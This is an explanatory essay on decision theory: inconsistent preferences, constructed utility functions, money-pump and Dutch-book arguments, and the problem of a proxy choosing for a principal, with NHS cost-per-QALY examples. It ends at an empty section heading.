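# Choosing for a person with inconsistent preferences: constructed utility functions and sure losses

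## What are inconsistent preferences, and what is a utility function?

People often choose on behalf of others, as when a trustee invests for a beneficiary or a doctor treats a patient who cannot speak. The person being chosen for is the *principal*, and the agent, institution or ethical framework that makes the choice is the *proxy*. A proxy who means to follow the principal's own wishes needs a way to describe them. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, describes them with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome and gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Only consistent preferences have a utility function, and people's actual preferences are often inconsistent. A proxy can then follow the preferences as they stand, or replace them with a *constructed utility function* built from what the principal has chosen or said. Philosophers and economists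 disagree about when such a function still represents the principal.

Suppose a friend who is abroad asks someone to rent a flat for her. She cares about size, the length of the commute and closeness to nature. Three flats are free, and they are the ones that Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, uses to show how easily a sensible person arrives at inconsistent preferences:

| | Size | Commute | Nature |
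|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | small | medium | close |
| Flat D | medium | short | far |
| Flat E | large | long | medium distance |

When the proxy asks about the flats in pairs, the friend prefers D to C, because D is larger and has the shorter commute. She prefers E to D, because E is larger and nearer to nature. And she prefers C to E, because C has the shorter commute and is nearer to nature. Ranked from best to worst, the flats are E, D, C by size; D, C, E by commute; and C, E, D by nearness to nature. Each of these rankings is consistent, and the cycle appears only because she chooses the flat in each pair that is better on two of the three criteria.

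Whichever flat the proxy takes, the friend would rather have had another. Comparing two flats, dropping the loser and comparing the winner with the third doesn't help, because the flat left until last always wins. If the proxy starts with C and D, the procedure ends at E; if it starts with D and E, it ends at C; and if it starts with C and E, it ends at D.

### Preferences and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Economists often use a less demanding definition, on which a person prefers X to Y if she would choose X when she had the choice. Broome (1999) adopts this definition for the sake of argument in *Ethics out of Economics*. If someone has no view about two options but must pick one, the economists' definition gives her a preference, while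 the first definition allows that she has none.

Write X ≽ Y for "the person finds X at least as good as Y". She strictly prefers X if X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, and she is indifferent if both hold. The standard theory then lays down four axioms, the last two of which concern gambles:

- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Continuity*: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between Y for sure and a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.
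- *Independence*: if X ≽ Y, then for any Z and any p, the gamble "X with probability p, otherwise Z" is at least as good as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

For a finite set of options, a person has a utility function that records her ranking if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. The friend has no such function, because her first two answers require u(D) > u(C) and u(E) > u(D), and therefore u(E) > u(C), while her third requires u(C) > u(E). The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it will accept a series of trades, called a *money pump*, that leaves her worse off for certain even though each trade is attractive to her.

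Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10, which some people find too strong. Many people say that no such risk exists, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped. Independence implies that if the friend prefers D to C, she should also prefer "D on heads, E on tails" to "C on heads, E on tails", because she gets the same flat on tails either way. This seems harmless in the abstract, but people violate it in the best-known counterexample to the theory, discussed below.

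### Reading utilities off gambles

A proxy who faces risk needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because comparing gambles by their average utility makes sense only if the gaps between the utilities are meaningful. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the prizes, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

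John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where meaningful gaps can come from. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences over gambles with known probabilities, including gambles whose prizes are further gambles. Those preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility,

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ,

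where the gamble gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. *Expected utility theory* is the view that rational preferences take this form. The theorem does not require anyone to do the sum. It says that a person who meets the axioms chooses as if she did.

Three outcomes are enough to see how the numbers arise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Now offer her Bangkok for sure against a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is ¾, then

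u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

The figure ¾ is her *probability equivalent* for Bangkok. If she had been indifferent at a chance of one in twenty, she would have considered Bangkok only slightly better than Amsterdam, since such a small chance of Cardiff would make up the difference.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, the same answer puts Bangkok at 4, and the new utilities are u′ = 4u + 1. Changing the zero and the unit in this way doesn't affect any of her choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Bangkok has four times the utility of Amsterdam on the second scale, but that ratio is undefined on the first, where Amsterdam is at 0, so it can't be a fact about her. Ratios of differences stay the same on both scales. For example, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is one third of the step from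 Amsterdam to Bangkok, since (1 − ¾)/¾ = (5 − 4)/(4 − 1) = ⅓.

For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare one person with another. Two people may give identical answers about the three cities even if the first loves Cardiff and the second merely dislikes it least. A proxy with several principals will need something beyond their utility functions to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

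### Three meanings of "utility"

The theorem doesn't settle what the utility numbers represent, and this causes a good deal of confusion about proxies. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* describes two readings found among decision theorists. On the formalist reading, the only psychological facts are about how the person ranks options, and the utility function redescribes that ranking. On the realist reading, the strength of her preferences is also a fact about her mind, and her ranking is evidence of it.

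The choice between these two readings affects what a proxy can hope to find. A formalist must conclude that the friend with the three flats has no utility function, so any function the proxy writes down is new. A realist can suppose that she wants space, quiet and short journeys to definite degrees, and that counting advantages misrepresents those degrees. But as Wedgwood points out, preferences that really do maximise expected utility must be transitive and independent on either reading; realism relaxes only the demand that she have a complete ranking over a suitably rich set of options.

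Economists also use "utility" for a person's welfare, meaning how well off she is. Broome thinks this double use has led some of them to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for her. As a counterexample, he says that he preferred to brush his teeth thoroughly, for their sake, until his dentist hinted that this was wearing them out.

That case involves a mistake, but preferences can fail to match welfare even when people are well informed and nobody has made a mistake, as another of Broome's examples shows. A flood is coming that will ruin the farmers on one side of a valley and make those on the other side rich, and there is no objective probability of its going either way. Every farmer is an optimist and thinks the water will probably go to the far side, so every farmer prefers taking the chance to paying for flood works. But doing without the works cannot be better for all of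 them, because any estimate of the odds that makes it a good bet for one side makes it a bad bet for the other. A utility function that perfectly summarised each farmer's preferences about the works would therefore still not measure how good the works were for that farmer.

Many welfare economists still use preferences to measure welfare, and not always out of confusion. Thoma describes the motive as anti-paternalist, in that economists defer to people's judgement about their own affairs, either because that judgement constitutes their welfare or out of respect for their autonomy. Deferring in this way is harder when people's preferences are inconsistent.

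### Four kinds of inconsistency

The friend's cycle is one kind of inconsistency, and dependence on a *frame* is another. A frame is a way of presenting a choice that changes the answer without changing the options. Thoma imagines someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature. She takes the small flat if she has just had an annoying journey, and the large one if the estate agent has hung up beautiful pictures of the countryside. This is inconsistent only if she regards the journey and the pictures as irrelevant. A restaurant's décor, for example, may change the meal, and then it belongs in the description of the option. A frame can also affect choices by shifting the point from which people measure gains and losses, since they tend to avoid risk when they compare gains and to seek it when they compare losses.

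Preferences can also change over time. The same person might choose the small flat on Monday and the large one on Tuesday, and pay an extra euro each day to get the one she prefers. Unless she learned something in between that explains the switch, her two choices give the proxy no reason to favour either flat. Unlike cycles, change over time and dependence on frames can occur even if a person satisfies all four axioms at every moment. She then has a different utility function for each day or frame, but the proxy needs a single one.

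The fourth kind concerns risk. The economist Maurice Allais proposed it in 1953, and Thoma restates it with prizes adjusted for inflation. Someone draws one ticket out of a hundred, and the person has to choose between S1 and R1, and then, separately, between S2 and R2:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (safer) | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
| R1 (riskier) | €250 million | €1.25 billion | nothing |
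| S2 (safer) | nothing | €250 million | €250 million |
| R2 (riskier) | nothing | €1.25 billion | nothing |

Many people choose S1 and R2. In the first choice, they see no reason to risk getting nothing when €250 million is certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing anyway, and the larger prize seems worth one more losing ticket.

No utility function for money yields this pair of choices. Let nothing have utility 0, €1.25 billion utility 1, and €250 million utility x. Choosing S1 requires x > 0.89x + 0.10, which simplifies to 0.11x > 0.10, or x > 10/11. Choosing R2 requires 0.10 > 0.11x, or x < 10/11. The table makes the reason visible. Within each choice the first column is the same for both options, and if one covers that column up, the two choices become identical. Independence requires the person to ignore the column, so she should take the safer option both times or the riskier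 option both times. Either would be consistent, and her actual answers do not say which way to correct them. (The argument assumes that money is all she cares about. If the bitterness of having thrown away a certain fortune counts as part of the outcome, "nothing" under R1 is a worse outcome than "nothing" under R2.)

Incomplete preferences differ from inconsistent ones. A person's preferences are *incomplete* when, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option will usually distinguish this from indifference. If the friend were indifferent between flats C and D, then a flat identical to D except for one more square metre should be better than C. If she still cannot say which is better, she was not indifferent. Incompleteness violates expected utility theory, since completeness is one of the axioms, but a proxy can often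 fill a gap without contradicting anything the principal has said. Richard Jeffrey and most decision theorists after him require only that the gaps can be filled in this way. With a cycle, an Allais pair or conflicting answers from two different days, the proxy has to set some answer aside. Still, gaps may lie behind many of these conflicts, because a person with no settled view who has to choose will choose somewhat arbitrarily, and her arbitrary choices need not agree with one another.

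### How common these patterns are

Few researchers dispute that people's choices vary from one occasion to the next. Participants who face the same pair of gambles many times often split their choices, sometimes almost evenly. Cycles are much more contentious. The classic evidence for them comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In its main experiment, eight students compared five gambles in all ten pairs, twenty times per pair. Tversky had picked the eight from eighteen volunteers because a first test suggested they were prone to cycles. He counted a gamble as preferred when a student chose it more than half the time, and by that measure some students' preferences formed a cycle.

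Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that a person's majority choices over many occasions can form a cycle even if her preferences never do on any one occasion. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and the orders from nearest to farthest are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. This is the same pattern as in the example of the three flats, with days in place of attributes.

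If a person has a transitive ranking on every occasion, even a different one each time, the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of B over C, minus that of A over C, cannot exceed 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against this limit, only one of the eight students exceeded it by a statistically significant margin. They repeated the experiment with eighteen unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same student, showed a significant violation, which is fewer than expected by chance.

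Researchers disagree about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. *Risky decision making* (2016) cites three failed attempts to reproduce it, while Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many individuals with predictable cycles. Much of the disagreement arises because the second review relies on majority choices, a measure that Regenwetter and colleagues object to. Regenwetter and colleagues' own test also has limits. They concede that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data, and a person with one fixed ranking can fail the test by making more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

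Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate real preferences from mistakes. People choose faster when their preference is stronger, so mistakes tend to be slow. If someone chooses X more often than Y among the choices made within one second, within two seconds and within every other time limit, they prefer X, whatever form the noise takes. In two older experiments, this method could determine the preference at every link in about 21% and 54% of the possible cycles, respectively. Of those, an average of 19% and 14% per participant were genuine cycles. Typically, someone repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then chose the original big prize with long odds over the option they had ended up with. This is good evidence that real cycles exist, but poor evidence of how often they occur in ordinary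 life, since both experiments used lotteries picked to study violations of transitivity.

The dispute matters less to a proxy than to a psychologist, because neither kind of record yields a single utility function. But it does affect how the proxy can resolve the inconsistency. The proxy has to find out which of the professor's daily rankings should count, but can't do the same for a true cycle, because no day has a ranking to pick.

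The evidence for the Allais pattern is stronger. Thoma reports that experiments have confirmed Allais's guess, and that people violate the theory in similar ways in more ordinary decisions. Some economists have suggested that noise could explain part of the evidence on risky choice. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues applied a method for separating preference from noise to new experimental data. They found a systematic preference for the pattern in the table that noise cannot explain.

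## How can inconsistent preferences lead to a sure loss?

Suppose the friend comes home and rents for herself instead of through a proxy. She still prefers flat D to C, E to D, and C to E. She holds the lease on C, and a letting agent who knows her tastes offers to move her to D for a fee of €200. She thinks D is worth the fee, so she pays. The agent then offers to move her from D to E for another €200, and she pays again. He then offers to move her from E back to C for the same fee, and because she prefers C to E, she pays a third time. She now has the lease she started with and €600 less, and the agent can repeat the same offers.

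The pump works only if each of her preferences is strong enough that she would pay the fee to swap. But if she strictly prefers one flat to another, there should be some amount, however small, that she would pay for it. With a smaller fee, it just takes more trades for her to lose the same amount.

The first money pump in print appears in Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), which credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation in a footnote. A department head offers a Mr S. the choice of a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500 and the higher salary when they differ by $1,000, so his preferences form a cycle, and the head charges him $25 for each change of post. Davidson and colleagues used the pump mainly as an illustration.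 They objected to cyclic preferences because a rational choice should leave no alternative that the chooser likes better, and Mr S. can't make such a choice because he will prefer another post to whichever one he takes.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each seem fair to a person but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose someone considers rain tomorrow 60% likely and a dry day 60% likely too. To her, €0.60 is a fair price for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and also for a ticket worth €1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends €1.20 and gets back €1, since exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses €0.20 in either weather.

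A person's *betting quotient* for an event is the price she regards as fair for a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens. If her quotients for rain and no rain add up to more than 1, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets and keep the excess. If they add up to less than 1, he can buy both tickets from her and keep the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result, known as the Dutch book theorem. Whenever betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. The axioms require that no probability falls below 0 or rises above 1, that certainties have probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees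 a loss.

The two arguments concern different faults, and fixing one leaves the other in place. The ticket buyer can lose her €0.20 even if her utility function for money is consistent, because the fault is in her probabilities. The renter's trades involve no uncertainty, so better probabilities wouldn't help her.

The bookmaker and the letting agent also differ in the timing of their offers. The bookmaker can offer both rain tickets at once, and anyone who adds up the prices will see the loss and decline. This is why Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, thinks nobody with even a little logical insight would fall for such a Dutch book. The letting agent makes his offers one at a time, and each is just a choice between two flats.

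### Paying for a gamble and paying to give it up

Violations of independence, such as the Allais choices, can also cost money. How this happens is easier to see with a simpler pair of choices, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses to introduce the axiom. Someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They have these preferences for the same reasons that lead people to the Allais choices.

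An exploiter can split the second choice into two stages. He will roll a die, and both tickets are worthless if it shows 5 or 6. If it shows 1 to 4, the safe ticket pays $1 million and the risky ticket pays $3 million on the toss of a coin. Before the roll, the safe ticket therefore gives a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the risky ticket gives a one-in-three chance of $3 million. She holds the safe ticket and pays $100 before the roll to exchange it for the risky one. If the die shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing and has lost her $100. Otherwise, she faces a coin toss for $3 million, prefers a sure $1 million, and pays another $100 to change back. Depending on the die, she ends up $100 or $200 worse off than if she had kept the safe ticket.

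To make money in this way from someone who makes the Allais choices, S1 and R2, the exploiter also needs to know which option she would prefer after learning that her ticket is one of the last eleven, numbers 90 to 100. At that point, the safer option gives €250 million for sure, and the riskier one gives ten chances in eleven of €1.25 billion. If she would prefer the sure sum, the exploiter can start her with S2, sell her R2, and sell S2 back to her when she learns this about her ticket. If she would prefer the gamble, he can start her with R1, sell her S1, and sell R1 back to her when she learns it. If she would be indifferent, neither scheme works. Gustafsson (2020) points out in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that choosing S1 and R2 doesn't commit her to any preference here.

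So he generalises an argument of Howard Raiffa's from 1968 that doesn't need one. Toss a coin, and give her R1 if it lands heads and S2 if it lands tails. In either case she will pay a small fee to switch, to S1 on heads and to R2 on tails. Now compare her overall chances before the toss:

| | €1.25 billion | €250 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switching (R1 or S2) | 5% | 50% | 45% |
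| Always switching (S1 or R2) | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The chances are identical, and she pays the fee whichever way the coin lands. This isn't yet a sure loss, because on some draws switching wins her a fortune she would otherwise have missed. Gustafsson makes the loss sure by adding an offer before the toss. For a smaller fee, the exploiter will go away and leave her with what she has. She accepts, since she expects to pay the larger fee later and gain nothing by it. She then loses the smaller fee on every draw, though she could have kept what she had for free.

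### Looking ahead

The usual objection to the simple pump is that it works only on someone who can't foresee the later offers. Suppose the renter knows that the letting agent will make exactly three offers, and that a refusal ends the dealing. She can reason backwards from the last offer, a method called *backward induction*. If she holds E, she will pay to swap it for C. Taking the second trade therefore means ending up with C and €600 less, which is worse than stopping at D with €200 less. She will therefore refuse the second trade, and knowing this, she can safely accept the first. She ends up with D, which she prefers to C even after paying €200, so the agent hasn't exploited her.

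Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump, but in 1997 he found a version that it doesn't stop. There are still three stages, but if she refuses an offer, the agent now makes it again at the next stage. At the last stage she will accept whatever trade she is offered, since nothing comes after it. Working back from there, each refusal means only that she makes one trade fewer in total. If she refuses the first offer, she will accept the next two and finish with E, €400 poorer. If she accepts it, she will accept all three and finish with C, €600 poorer. She prefers C to E by more than the extra €200, so she accepts and pays €600 in total for the flat she already had, even though she saw the whole scheme in advance.

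Gustafsson points out that this argument requires her to assume she would choose rationally after a refusal, even though refusing was itself irrational. Someone who has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. His "upfront" pump avoids this assumption. In the flats example, she starts with C, and the agent first offers to go away for €200. If she declines, he offers her E in exchange for C, free of charge. If she declines that too, he offers her D in exchange for C, also free. Accepting any offer ends the dealing.

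At the third offer she would take D, since she prefers it to C. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between E and D, and she would take E. So at the first offer she is choosing between C for €200 and E for nothing. She prefers C even at that price, so she pays. She could have kept C for free by declining all three offers. In this version she loses the money because she foresees that she wouldn't decline the later ones.

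The same trick works on the holder of the two lottery tickets. An exploiter gives her the risky ticket and tells her that if the die shows 1 to 4, she may exchange it for the safe one at no charge. She knows she would make the exchange, so she in effect holds the safe ticket. Before the roll, she prefers the risky one, so she pays the exploiter to withdraw the offer.

### Keeping to a plan

In all these cases the person would avoid the loss if she decided at the start to refuse every offer and then did so. Edward McClennen calls this *resolute choice*. A resolute person considers all the outcomes she could reach, picks a plan that leads to a good one, and carries it out. To do this, she must be able to choose one of the flats when all three are available. Some people with cyclical preferences can do that, perhaps by regarding the three as equally worthy of choice. A person who can't do it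 can't settle on a plan, so she can't use resolute choice to avoid the loss.

Gustafsson asks what it would mean for the renter to be resolute when the agent makes his last offer, D for C, and she prefers D. If she keeps C anyway, she acts against her preference at the moment of choice, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences so that she now wants C, she has avoided the sure loss by giving up her cyclic preferences, and the conclusion of the money-pump argument is that she should give them up. She might say instead that she cares about sticking to her plans, so that "C as planned" is a better outcome than plain C. Gustafsson replies that her reasons for making the plan have lapsed by then, and that a past decision is not in itself a reason to act, just as money already spent is not.

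That answer depends on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from it. People who value keeping their resolutions will not find this principle obvious. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that recent work by Thornley and Petersen on incomplete preferences strongly challenges the principle, and with it the claim that rationality requires the axioms.

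Rabinowicz takes a middle position on resoluteness. He sees it as a form of self-control, which people have in different degrees and can train. He thinks it is good to have but that a person can be rational without it, because what someone ought to do now depends on her present beliefs and values, including her beliefs about how well she will keep to a plan.

### Refusing to trade

A simpler reply is that people do not have to accept every trade they prefer. A person may decline to bet, avoid clever bookmakers or never meet one. The ticket buyer might also gain from her odds, because someone who bought both rain tickets from her at €0.60 each would give her a sure gain of €0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek has used this symmetry between sure losses and sure gains to construct a mock "Czech book" argument for violating the probability axioms. He answers it by letting people accept bets that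 are better than fair as well as fair ones. Someone with consistent odds can then also make sure gains if a bookmaker offers them, but only inconsistent odds expose her to sure losses.

Gustafsson concedes that money pumps are rare. His argument relies on the idea that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. If her preferences would force her to pay for nothing in some possible situation, they are already defective in her present one. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, observes that several standard objections show how to escape exploitation without removing the irrationality. That's a fair point against someone who defends her cyclic preferences by avoiding letting agents. But it also means the irrationality must consist in something other than the lost money.

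In *On money pumps* (2001), Cubitt and Sugden challenge the link between exploitation and the axioms more directly. They formally define invulnerability to money pumps and "maximal opportunism", which requires, roughly, that a person doesn't protect herself merely by passing up gains. They show that behaviour can have both properties while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. They have to add two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking and the "sure-thing principle", a close relative of independence.

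A person can have inconsistent preferences and still avoid a sure loss. Suppose the renter remembers which flats she has held and never pays to get one of them back. She still chooses D over C, E over D and C over E when each pair is offered separately, with no earlier trades. But she refuses the agent's third offer because she would be paying to return to C. No single ranking of the flats describes her choices, since they depend on her history, yet the simple pump causes her no overall loss. Gustafsson would object that she is letting past trades influence a present choice. This objection again relies on separability, which isn't established by the fact that she would otherwise lose money. Cubitt and Sugden's result therefore limits what the sure loss can prove by itself. An argument for the axioms also needs a principle about how a rational person chooses over time.

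### Rebuilding the case axiom by axiom

Gustafsson accepts that burden and lists the principles each of his arguments needs. All the full money pumps rely on separability and the principle that it's irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The upfront pump works for cycles of any length. His separate pump against incomplete preferences is more contested, and he uses completeness in much of his later argument.

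Transitivity takes more work, because it can fail without a full cycle of strict preferences. As Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes, the classic pump doesn't reach these cases. Suppose the renter prefers E to D but is indifferent between D and C, and between C and E. She has no reason to pay for a swap between flats she likes equally, so the pump stalls. One of Gustafsson's solutions is to offer lotteries in which a die picks the flat:

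| | Die shows 1–2 | Die shows 3–4 | Die shows 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | E | D | C |
| Lottery 2 | D | C | E |
| Lottery 3 | C | E | D |

If the roll is 1 or 2, she prefers the flat she gets from lottery 1 to the one she gets from lottery 2. On any other roll, she likes the two flats equally. She should therefore prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer lottery 2 to lottery 3, and lottery 3 to lottery 1. These preferences form a strict cycle over lotteries, so the upfront pump applies to them.

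The money pump with the two lottery tickets rules out one kind of violation of independence, in which someone prefers A to B but prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A. Expected utility theory also excludes preferring A to B while being indifferent between the two chances. To rule that out, Gustafsson needs completeness and transitivity as well.

The sure-loss argument is weakest for continuity. Suppose someone would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar. An exploiter can charge her a fixed sum to remove a risk as close to zero as he likes. She gets almost nothing for her money, but she does get a slightly lower risk of death, and Gustafsson calls this only "almost a money-pump argument". Many people would pay the sum without feeling cheated.

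### Does the loss give her a reason to change?

The renter might answer that she never made a bad trade. She valued each improvement at more than the €200 she paid for it, so by her own valuations the three together were worth more than €600. If those valuations can be trusted, she has no reason to be troubled by the total.

The total should trouble her because, by her own valuation, C and €600 is better than C alone, and this comparison doesn't involve weighing space against commuting time. This preference conflicts with her other three, so she has to give something up, and hardly anyone would give up the preference for keeping her money. Even without the fees, Davidson and colleagues' complaint about Mr S. applies to her, because her preferences don't determine which flat she should take.

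This reply holds only if she cares about nothing but the leases. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings*, the argument requires describing outcomes coarsely enough that past trades don't affect what she now wants. If she lived in each flat for a year and enjoyed the change, those three years may have been worth the €600. But she got nothing for her money if the agent made all three swaps in one afternoon.

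Rabinowicz doubts that even a genuine sure loss proves irrationality, because well-grounded preferences and beliefs can still lose a person money. Suppose a woman is 75% confident of some claim, on good evidence, and knows that a brainwashing tomorrow will reduce her confidence to 50%. Today she will pay 15 for a ticket worth 20 if the claim is true, and tomorrow she will sell it for 10. The two trades lose her 5 for certain, but her present confidence is what the evidence supports. Or suppose a couple share their money but make decisions separately. The wife prefers flat D to C and C to E, while the husband prefers E to D. The letting agent sells D to the wife, then E to the husband, then C to the wife. The couple end up back with C and have lost €600, although neither partner has inconsistent preferences.

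These examples support preferences that change over time more strongly than they support cycles. The couple resemble someone who wants the small flat on Monday and the large one on Tuesday. Each trade reflects a coherent view, and the loss occurs because the trades aren't coordinated. The renter, by contrast, has one unchanging set of preferences and can't act on all of them. She has to either revise one or, like the resolute planner, stop letting her preference of the moment decide.

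Avoiding the pump's losses gives her no reason to revise one preference rather than another, because reversing any one of the three would stop the losses completely. Each reversal leaves her ranking the flats by a single criterion: nearness to nature if she comes to prefer C to D, commute if D to E, and size if E to C. The same is true of the ticket buyer, who can stop her losses by lowering her odds on either rain or a dry day to 40%, or by lowering both to 50%.

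## What changes when one agent chooses for another?

Suppose the friend is abroad again and a proxy rents for her. She has told the proxy which flat she prefers in each pair and given the proxy access to her bank account. The proxy starts with the lease on flat C, and the letting agent makes the same three offers as before. Each time, the proxy sees from her answers that she prefers the flat on offer and pays the €200. When she comes home, she has the lease on flat C and €600 less in her account.

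She might have made the same trades herself, but she might also have become suspicious after the second payment or found that she cared less about nature than she had thought. A proxy who only looks up her answers gives her no chance to do either. The proxy also has less reason to be careful, since the €600 is not the proxy's own money.

### Who can take advantage

To run this scheme, the letting agent has to know her preferences and control the order of the offers, as the department head did with Mr S. A dishonest proxy could run it more easily, because the friend has told the proxy her preferences and doesn't see which offers the proxy considers. If the proxy earns a €50 commission on each new lease, three swaps bring in €150, and her own answers seem to justify each swap.

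Whoever words the questions can exploit her too. *Debiasing or regularisation?* (Sugden, 2022) describes someone who has won a competition and can take either €100 or a lottery ticket with an even chance of €250 or nothing. If she thinks of both prizes as gains, she may prefer the ticket. If she thinks of the €100 as already hers, the ticket means an even chance of losing €100 or gaining another €150, and she may prefer to keep the money. An adviser can describe the choice in the first way and charge her €1 to take the ticket, then describe it in the second way and charge her €1 to change back.

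He can steer her choice without the fees. If he wants her to hold the ticket, he can describe the choice in the first way and stop there. Her bank statement will show nothing odd, and he can truthfully report that she chose the ticket.

### Losses without an exploiter

A principal can also lose when nobody is trying to take advantage of her. The Effective Altruism Forum post *there are no coherence theorems* counts a loss as exploitation only if someone else gains from it. The broader fault is choosing a *dominated* option, which gives up something the chooser values for nothing in return.

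Health care provides the clearest cases. Health economists measure benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, which combine how long patients live with how well. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half that quality. Suppose a health service pays £40,000 per QALY when officials consider a new drug and the patients waiting for it, but refuses to pay £20,000 per QALY when the same benefit is described as shorter waiting times. If it spends £40 million under the first description, it buys 1,000 QALYs when it could have bought 2,000 under the second, even though nobody has cheated it and all the money has gone on health care.

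*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a general version of this argument. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. Unless he funds every option below some single price per life and rejects every option above it, he could save more lives by moving money around. This holds exactly only if the options are small enough, because an administrator with $4 million left can't fund a $5 million programme, however good it is.

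He doesn't have to value all lives equally, but his weights have to stay the same from one decision to the next. To adapt an example from the same essay, suppose he moves money to save two children instead of eight old people. Later he gives up saving one child to save two old people, and then gives up saving another child to save three. Together, the three decisions save no additional children, and three more old people die. He can't defend that result by saying children matter more, or that old people do.

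Fixed weights would also answer the complaint against the health service. If it values a QALY for dying patients at more than twice a QALY for others, it can consistently pay £40,000 for a dying patient's QALY and refuse to pay £20,000 for anyone else's. It is inconsistent only if officials would themselves judge the two benefits equal when comparing them directly.

The stakes can be large in Britain's National Health Service. Claxton (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Pricing*, reported that NICE, the body that assesses new drugs for the service, approved them at an average of just over £40,000 per QALY, while £13,000 spent elsewhere in the service gained one QALY. At those rates, £10 million spent on new drugs gains about 250 QALYs and displaces care that would have provided about 770. The Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate budget, did worse. In 2013/14 it spent £231 million on 19,282 patients. If each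 of them gained three months at 70% of full quality, which Claxton considers optimistic, they gained 3,374 QALYs while other patients lost 17,821.

These figures depend on an estimate of what extra spending achieves, and they don't show that a frame caused the difference. Many people think cancer patients should have priority, but to justify the fund they would have to value a cancer patient's QALY about five times as highly as anyone else's. Claxton adds that some of the patients who lost care were severely ill too, so any extra weight for severity has to apply to them as well.

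A government may also have aims other than health. In late 2025 the UK government confirmed that it would raise NICE's official limit from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from the US government and drug companies, not to new evidence about what the money could buy elsewhere. With the higher limit, NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year.

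If the government is knowingly giving up some health to attract investment, its choices may be consistent. But Vallejo-Torres and colleagues think NICE should then acknowledge the trade-off in its published methods. They call the health losses "diffuse, invisible and politically silent". The friend can see her losses on her bank statement, but a patient whose clinic has lost funding can't tell that a drug approval was the cause.

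### What a proxy owes the principal

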